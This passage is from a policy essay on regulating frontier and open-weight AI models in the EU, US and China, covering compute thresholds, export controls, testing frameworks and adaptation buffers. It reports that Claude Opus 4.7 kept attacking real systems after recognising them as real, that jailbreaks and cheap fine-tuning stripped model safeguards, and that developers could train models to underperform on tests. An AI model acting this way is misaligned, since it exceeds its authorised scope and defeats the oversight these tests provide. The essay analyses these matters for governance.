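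Someone who modifies a model can also become its "provider", the Act's term for the company responsible. Under the guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and the new provider's duties cover only the changes. For V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost under $2 million at DeepSeek's assumed prices. This threshold is much lower than the one in SB 1047, but some important changes would still fall below it. If another company had turned V3 into R1, it would have used only about 5% of V3's training compute and would not have become a provider.

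The Commission also oversaw a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. About two dozen companies had signed it by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among these first signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, and the Commission has to examine their compliance more closely.

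The Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model. Neither power is easy to use against a company with no European office or assets. Italy's data protection authority faced a small version of this problem in January 2025, when DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, but Italians could still download R1.

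DeepSeek was more cooperative later. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers. A regulator can win concessions from a foreign developer that wants local customers, though clearer warnings are easy to provide.

Some developers try to avoid Europe altogether. Tencent's license for its Hunyuan models, for example, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. If a developer clearly rules out the European market, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that still builds the model into a European product as the provider. This helps the Commission because that company is usually within reach of the law. But the company may know little about how the developer trained the model, so it could have trouble supplying the documents the Act requires.

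### A control on closed weights only

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced the AI Diffusion rule on January 13, 2025. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the bureau would presumably have refused licenses for most destinations outside a group of close allies.

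The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) did not require a license for published weights. It says this followed the bureau's general practice, and cites a 2024 government report on open-weight models. That report found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor them instead.

The best open model also affected which closed models needed a license. According to WilmerHale, the rule left out any closed model that was less powerful than the most powerful published one, and measured power by training compute. The control line was therefore

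L = max(10^26 FLOP, C_open)

where C_open is the compute used to train the largest published model. In January 2025 the largest with a known figure was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so L was 10^26. If Meta had then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, L would have risen to that amount, and another company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP without a license. WilmerHale mentions no requirement that the published model be American, so a Chinese release could apparently have raised the line as well.

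The idea was sensible, because guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But under the rule, an open model would have counted as better only if its developer had used more compute. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the bureau announced the rule, but had trained it with far too little compute to raise L. The more efficient open developers became, the longer the rule would have protected closed models whose abilities were already available in open ones.

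The rule also covered weights made abroad. If a Chinese company trained a closed model above L on American chips, it would in principle have needed an American license to send the weights to another country, unless it published them. The rule also exempted closed models built on published weights if the extra training took no more than 10^25 FLOP or 10% of the training compute, whichever was higher.

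The control on weights never had much practical effect. The bureau believed no existing model met the criteria, and most companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* notes that the Trump administration withdrew the rule just before that date.

The administration did use export controls against closed models a year later. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* mentions an abrupt order in June 2026 that covered Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and temporarily left nobody able to use Fable 5. The order worked because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled and could turn off access. The administration had no comparable way to stop people from using GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download.

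### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", classifies models by tests of their hacking ability rather than by compute. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that federal agencies had 60 days to design classified tests and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

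A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). After this period of government access, the next step is a limited release to "trusted partners", which the developer chooses with the government.

Participation is voluntary. The order says it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI" before the May draft, referring to the agency that approves drugs. The clause means the order cannot be used to require such approval for models, although Congress could still pass a law that does.

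Levi and colleagues describe the definition as depending on a model's cyber capability, not on whether its weights are public. An open-weight model could therefore qualify, and its developer could let the government test it and give defenders early access before publishing the weights. In principle, this would work well for open models, because the government would see them while the developer could still decide not to publish.

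A Chinese developer has little reason to take part. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal security resources, but a Chinese company could expect few of those benefits. Taking part would also mean giving an American intelligence agency an unreleased product. The US government can still test Chinese models once they are on sale or available to download, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

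### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to Chinese open models in July. A commentary in Just Security described officials weighing restrictions on Chinese models, and news reports raised the possibility of a ban. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the concerns and told Axios that excellent open models "should be used".

On July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, 25 companies and organizations released a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery. The number of signatories roughly doubled within a day, and OpenAI and Google joined. Many of these companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, have a commercial interest in open models.

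The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, argues that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can examine open models for faults. These arguments have some force, but most of them apply equally to open models from American companies, so they don't show that Americans need Chinese ones in particular. The Just Security commentary points out that the letter never mentions China, although the restrictions Washington was discussing were on Chinese models.

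That commentary opposes both a ban and doing nothing. It recommends more testing of Chinese models, so that the government and companies know the risks, and direct action to weaken their developers. More testing would be useful under almost any policy. A general ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using the models, but criminals could still get copies from other countries. It would therefore be more effective at reducing American companies' dependence on Chinese developers than at preventing misuse. The government had not adopted such a ban by November 20, when two House committee chairmen recommended narrower limits.

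### The August framework exempts open models

The administration finished its testing framework at the end of July and went over it with leading AI companies on August 4. It did not publish the text, so public accounts rely on people who had seen it or heard about it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and exempts American open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption, citing three unnamed people, but described it as applying to open models generally.

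Chinese models appear to be outside the framework, whether open or closed. The list of companies it is likely to cover is even shorter than in 2023. Ramkumar expected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to have to take part, but possibly not Meta or SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The phrase "state-of-the-art" also makes "frontier" relative to other models again, although the June order called for a fixed level of ability on classified tests. A closed model could therefore drop out of review when a competitor overtakes it. According to Ramkumar, people familiar with the framework expected companies and officials to disagree about which models the phrase includes.

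The White House did not explain the exemption. Tech Brew suggested two likely reasons. One is that a safety review achieves little if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The other, which it considered more important, is that lighter rules might encourage American companies to build open models that compete with China's. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was very interested in ways to build American open models and wanted them to have "the preferential adoption by planet Earth".

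The first reason would justify ignoring the safeguards in a review but not skipping the review, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testing before release is also more valuable when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The second reason is stronger, because even a voluntary review can delay a release by a month, and a startup may not have employees with the security clearances needed to discuss classified tests.

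The main objection to the framework is that it treats open and closed models of similar ability differently. Forkast gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which in one documented case kept attacking real computer systems even after identifying them as real. The framework would subject a closed model that did this to review but exempt an open model with the same ability. Forkast also reports that the administration has signaled this exclusion could change.

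For now, the exemption probably lets few dangerous models through, because American companies keep their most capable models closed. The risk would grow if the policy succeeded, because an American company that caught up with Kimi K3 and published its model would give everyone an ability that the government reviews when OpenAI or Anthropic sells access to it.

The framework's secrecy makes all this harder to judge. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), so the largest companies knew the rules and potential competitors did not.

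A nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government replied on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding them in full. One was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. There seems to be less reason to keep secret which kinds of developer the framework covers.

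### American companies that use Chinese models

Some American companies were already using Chinese models in their products while officials discussed restrictions. In April 2026 two House committees began investigating three of them: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published their report on November 20.

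Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes what the companies said about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one.

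Ordinary trade rules do little to control open weights. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Because these downloads are free, spending figures are also a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes.

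Customers may not know which model they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, which it sells as its own model, on a base from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an outside developer identified the base. Lee Robinson, who works on Anysphere's Cursor, then said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model. If so, Anysphere's training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, far above the threshold of one-third of the original model's compute that makes a company a provider under the European guidelines. Europe could therefore hold Anysphere responsible for Composer 2 even if it never enforced its rules against Moonshot.

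In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen think the models could be harder to remove, because people can rename and modify them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

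The companies' own evidence is less alarming. DoorDash said that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch almost immediately for most other uses. The committees also accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Three companies are a small sample, though, and a utility or hospital with fewer engineers might take much longer to switch.

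The chairmen also worry about faults that ordinary tests would miss. According to Bot Mutiny, they cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This risk would remain even if the models ran on American servers, because the fault is in the model.

The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China say that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds for hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. That lag is slightly shorter than most estimates. They also cite a test in which the Z.ai model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after roughly $4,400 of further work.

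The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American program to build open-weight models. It also recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the most sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the federal ban. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. These are proposals from two chairmen, and most would need action by Congress or a federal agency.

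Disclosure is probably the most practical of these ideas. With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot, and a company could find every product that uses a faulty model. Disclosure applies to the American seller, so it doesn't depend on a Chinese developer's cooperation. It would still miss companies that hide a model's origin, unless investigators could identify the model from its behavior or weights.

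These measures would do much less to stop attackers. The chairmen describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in American products would not have prevented those attacks, because the attacker needed only a copy of the model and a computer to run it.

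## Do Chinese developers and authorities apply the frontier category to themselves?

Some Chinese companies and institutes have used the term "frontier AI" in safety pledges and guides since 2024, but few companies publish the tests those documents call for. Chinese law mostly regulates AI services and the content they produce. In October 2026 the government proposed export rules that single out the largest models, but it planned to approve their open release almost automatically. The Chinese government's choices matter abroad because it can give orders to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, while US and EU authorities mostly can't.

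### How the term reached China

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among them, though MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each company made promises that no government could enforce. It would decide which severe risks were intolerable, test its models for them, and publish a framework explaining its approach by February 2025. It would also not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own limits.

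Zhipu signed up to the Seoul text, which defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, that definition probably excluded Zhipu's own models in 2024, which trailed the best American ones, though the company hoped to build models that would qualify.

That December, a broader group of seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public more about their safety measures, and study the risks of newer systems such as agents. These commitments were similar to those American companies made to the White House in 2023. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they did not require companies to set limits or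 hold back models that exceeded them.

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. According to Tse and colleagues, its second version covers hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The framework is a non-binding guide, but the lab used it to test a range of Chinese and American models in 2025. The lab found that none had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology.

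The companion guide for open-weight models, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai in November 2026, has its own definition of "frontier", which covers open models whose abilities in dangerous fields "approach or match the current frontier". This definition is relative, but it compares models on dangerous abilities rather than general ability. Kimi K3 is hard to classify under it because the model ranked near the top in general ability but was well behind the best models in hacking.

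### What companies publish

In December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. The list included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so being outside the West doesn't fully explain the absence of Chinese companies. Z.ai helped write the open-weight guide 21 months after the deadline, but the guide is advice for developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to any limits.

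The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. Its first three sets of grades were:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu / Z.ai | D | F | D |
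| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− |

The institute changed its criteria between editions, so Z.ai's fall and recovery may mean little. It noted in July 2025 that companies score higher on the index for voluntary policies and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese business, and that Chinese companies are already subject to binding rules. By the end of 2025 the Chinese companies scored close to Meta and xAI, and the clearest gap was between three American companies and all the others.

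Companies may also test more than they publish. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for risks such as self-replication and hacking. The version of the R1 paper published in Nature that month included a safety assessment. DeepSeek rated R1 about as safe as GPT-4o, and safer when its own service filtered prompts and responses. It warned that anyone with the weights could remove the protections by fine-tuning the model. But the assessment mostly measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, rather than how much it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

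Outside tests suggest that the safeguards were weak. When CAISI used a common jailbreak in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The British and American institutes found in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. Weak safeguards matter less in an open model, since a determined attacker can remove good ones too. They matter more with careless or unskilled users, and as a sign of how much effort the developer made.

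Chinese developers had started to change their practice by the autumn of 2026, at least for hacking. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks on safety grounds, and Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Neither step amounts to a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### What Chinese law regulates

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and internal use. A provider whose service could sway public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. It must also keep out prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the state.

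The test that goes with registration shows that the authorities cared about risks ranging from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Under requirements from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, a company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 such risks. Testers then drew at least 1,000 of the questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it was supposed to refuse.

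The same test applies to a small chatbot and a trillion-parameter model, and a model doesn't fail just because it is good at hacking. The rules are also poorly suited to open release. Most leading developers run a chatbot in China and have to register it, but a company that only posted weights for foreigners to download would arguably not be offering a public service in China.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that wrote those requirements, has shown more interest in catastrophic risk than the test suggests. The 2024 requirements advised providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. In September 2025 TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons. The framework recommends grading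 risk partly by how intelligent a system is, but sets no threshold for test scores or compute.

TC260 treats open-source models as a source of particular risks, because faults spread to everything people build on them and criminals can retrain them. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that developers work more closely with open-source communities on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. These recommendations are not binding, and defining prohibited uses does little to stop criminals.

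### Openness and control

Xi Jinping publicly backed open models when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, promising to support open source and to provide AI as an "international public good". He had never attended the conference before, according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026). China also launched an organization for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 the same day.

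Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi's speech was not a simple endorsement of open weights. Xi's first point was about openness, but his second was about risk and control, and he ended by calling for better protection against losing control of AI. Xi's phrase for openness also dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to balance them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), which Webster co-wrote, judged that state support played a substantial role in the success of China's open models and might not last.

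Others expected limits on releases soon. In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thought China might find models with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that the commerce ministry had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to two unnamed sources, they discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. The limits might apply only to future models. Officials were also worried about Mythos, partly because they feared that Washington would use it against China.

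The same story describes a proposal from Chinese legal experts who met in May to discuss regulating open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could not be released openly and would stay private or inside China. This is close to an absolute definition of frontier AI.

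Webster doubts that fear of dissent would push Beijing toward such a ban. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, so the police could probably trace anyone who used a model to organize large numbers of people. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

A cyberattack on Chinese systems is a more plausible trigger, and an attack that officials could blame on a Chinese model would also embarrass the country abroad. Webster still expects officials to act more slowly than many foreigners hope, because China was already vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, and because an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. The second reason becomes weaker as models do more of the work themselves.

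Someone might also show that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen. Officials could then stop open releases, but Webster notes that they might instead require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals, and might consider that enough even if foreign experts didn't.

Chinese experts also told Webster that being about six months behind has an advantage. If advanced models are dangerous in some unexpected way, American companies will probably find out first, and Beijing will have time to block the next open release. This argument is reasonable for dangers that quickly become public, but weaker when an American company keeps the details of a problem to itself or when the damage takes longer than six months to appear.

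The release of GLM-5.3 soon partly settled Webster's question about what would happen when an open model approached Mythos. The two House committees had cited a finding that Z.ai's newest open model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Beijing still let Z.ai publish the weights. Either officials thought the benefits were worth the risk, or they did not yet have a process for blocking a release.

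Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, a decision Webster attributes mainly to commercial reasons. It returned to open release with the top version of Qwen 3.8.

### The export rules of October 2026

On October 16 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. According to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026), the restrictions cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as top-ranked models, which suggests that the restrictions depend on performance as well as size.

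This appears to be the first Chinese rule to single out the most advanced general-purpose models. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8, at 2.4 trillion, are above the 2 trillion threshold, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is below it. Anyone can check the number of parameters in a published model, which is not true of training compute. But parameter count is a crude measure, especially for mixture-of-experts models, and a developer could stay under the threshold and train for longer instead.

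A new open release would get through easily. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revised Export Catalog*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, set out how the ministry would treat a restricted model in different situations:

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| By downloading a model that is already public | Not covered |
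| By downloading a newly published model | Near-automatic license for the developer |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Near-automatic license available |
| On other servers abroad, such as a customer's | Ordinary export license |

A Chinese company could therefore publish a restricted model for the whole world more easily than it could install the model for one foreign customer. This makes little sense as a way to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but more sense if Beijing mainly wants to stop foreign companies from acquiring closed Chinese technology while open models keep winning users. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule also did not restrict published weights.

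The government gives safety as a reason for some of the controls. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. The ministry said that non-state actors or malicious entities could endanger China and the rest of humanity if they obtained such tools. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to general-purpose models that can write malicious code. If it did, it could cover many leading models. If it applied only to specialized tools, a company could still publish a general model that does the same job.

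The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China calls "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data" whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defense and core government work. These rules do more to protect state secrets than to protect the public from capable models.

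The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to Phoenix's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalog* (2026). That policy is better suited to protecting a technological lead than to controlling dangerous tools, since malware can still do damage after better malware appears.

The government acted before the list was final. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including by licensing them for use abroad. On October 22, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could now release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the approval mainly concerned the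 transfer of the technology. DeepSeek registered even though its largest published model has fewer than 2 trillion parameters. It may have been preparing a larger model, or it may have met another of the criteria.

Registration could still become important because it gives the government notice of an open release while there is time to stop it. The American order of June 2026 had the same aim, but participation was voluntary, and the framework that followed exempted American open models. China's requirement is compulsory. However, its registration form mainly covers the buyer, the country, the intended use and the expected price, which fit a free download poorly. The main items do not include safety test results. If Beijing later decides to restrict dangerous open models, it could add those results to a process that companies already know.

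### The talks with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said the first round would cover the risks of both countries' frontier models. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that when the two leaders met again in Washington in September, they set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named for the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

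On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) likewise described a dialogue about testing and alerts. After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

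None of these accounts mentions open weights. The plan to share testing methods could still help with open models, which can't be recalled if testers find a problem after release. But the two governments have agreed only to exchange methods, and neither has promised to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

A more basic problem with the incident channel is that the developer of an open model may not know when someone misuses a downloaded copy. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, Moonshot would have no record of it, and Beijing might first hear of the attack from Washington. Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

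## If rules cannot rest on a few developers, what else can they rest on?

Even if dozens of developers can build capable models, a few will usually reach each new ability first. A government that watches those few can learn what many others will soon be able to do. Pilz, Heim and Brown made this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), before open-weight models came close to the best closed ones. It is still a good reason to keep part of the old design.

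### The leaders as an early warning

The argument starts from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified images in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost about $5, because chips had become cheaper and algorithms needed less computation. Pilz and colleagues combined the two improvements in one function:

performance = f(money spent on training compute)

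The rise in f over time has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model. Both effects help all developers, so the companies that spend the most stay ahead even as others reach the level those companies had before.

Pilz and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary "Capability X". A large company reaches it first, a smaller company follows once costs fall, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large company is well beyond X. If X is dangerous, the large company should find out first, and society has time to prepare before the others catch up.

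A simple extension of the model gives a rough idea of how long that takes. If two developers have equally good methods and fixed budgets, then

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A follower with a third of the leader's compute is 19 months behind if algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, but only about 7 months behind if it improves sixfold every year. Faster progress in algorithms therefore leaves less warning before a follower matches the leader's current capabilities, even when the leader keeps the same advantage in compute.

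Open release shortens the delay again. If the smaller company in the example publishes its weights, the individual gets Capability X the same day and only has to pay to run it, instead of waiting until training becomes cheap.

The record on hacking mostly supports their argument. The large jumps of April 2026 came from two closed models, and the best open model that October was still six or seven months behind. The argument is weaker for specialized models. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, so a small laboratory could build a dangerous biological model before any large company had encountered the danger. The leaders also lose their advantage if an ability has a ceiling. Once a program reads almost every handwritten digit correctly, for instance, a bigger budget can't improve it much, and everyone else catches up.

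A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Developers may not notice a dangerous ability, or keep quiet about it for commercial reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. That would help with early warning, since the evaluators could see a model long before its release.

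### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the 2023 workshop summary on defining frontier AI, calls the lag between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from criminals indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards.

She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets, a distinction much like the one between relative and absolute definitions of frontier AI. A government can follow the frontier by watching the largest projects. But a model with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years after that ability first appears. To keep the ability from everyone, a government would have to watch more people each year, and its efforts would still become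 less effective.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land is a suspect because soil naturally contains a little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also uses the nuclear comparison, noting that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military force, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. A published model has no such bottleneck, since copying it costs almost nothing.

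Toner proposes using the buffer to prepare instead. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely used security software, and planning for recovery from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, preparing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

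The buffer starts when people can clearly see an ability coming, which may be before any company releases a model with it. Suppose an open model follows a closed one by six months, and officials see the closed model 114 days before release, the gap Cloutier and colleagues estimated for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. The buffer then grows from six months to almost ten. Early testing of closed models can therefore help with open ones, even when the government has no power over the companies that publish them.

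Toner also supports modest delays in open release, which would lengthen the buffer, but she opposes trying to stop the spread forever. Ten months may still be too short for organizations that are slow to update their software. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems escaping human control.

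In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also argued that limiting which AI systems people develop becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks useful applications. They wanted societies to reduce the harm an AI ability causes at any given level of spread. Two of the co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, had done much of the early work on frontier regulation and compute, so support for adaptation doesn't come only from opponents of those ideas.

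### Regulating large companies instead of models

A government that wants early warning still has to decide whom to watch. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the paper, which Dean Ball co-wrote before joining the White House science office.

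A law of this kind could identify a company by, for example, its yearly spending on AI research, and make it responsible for managing risk across all its work. The law would cover Anthropic even though most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. It could also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

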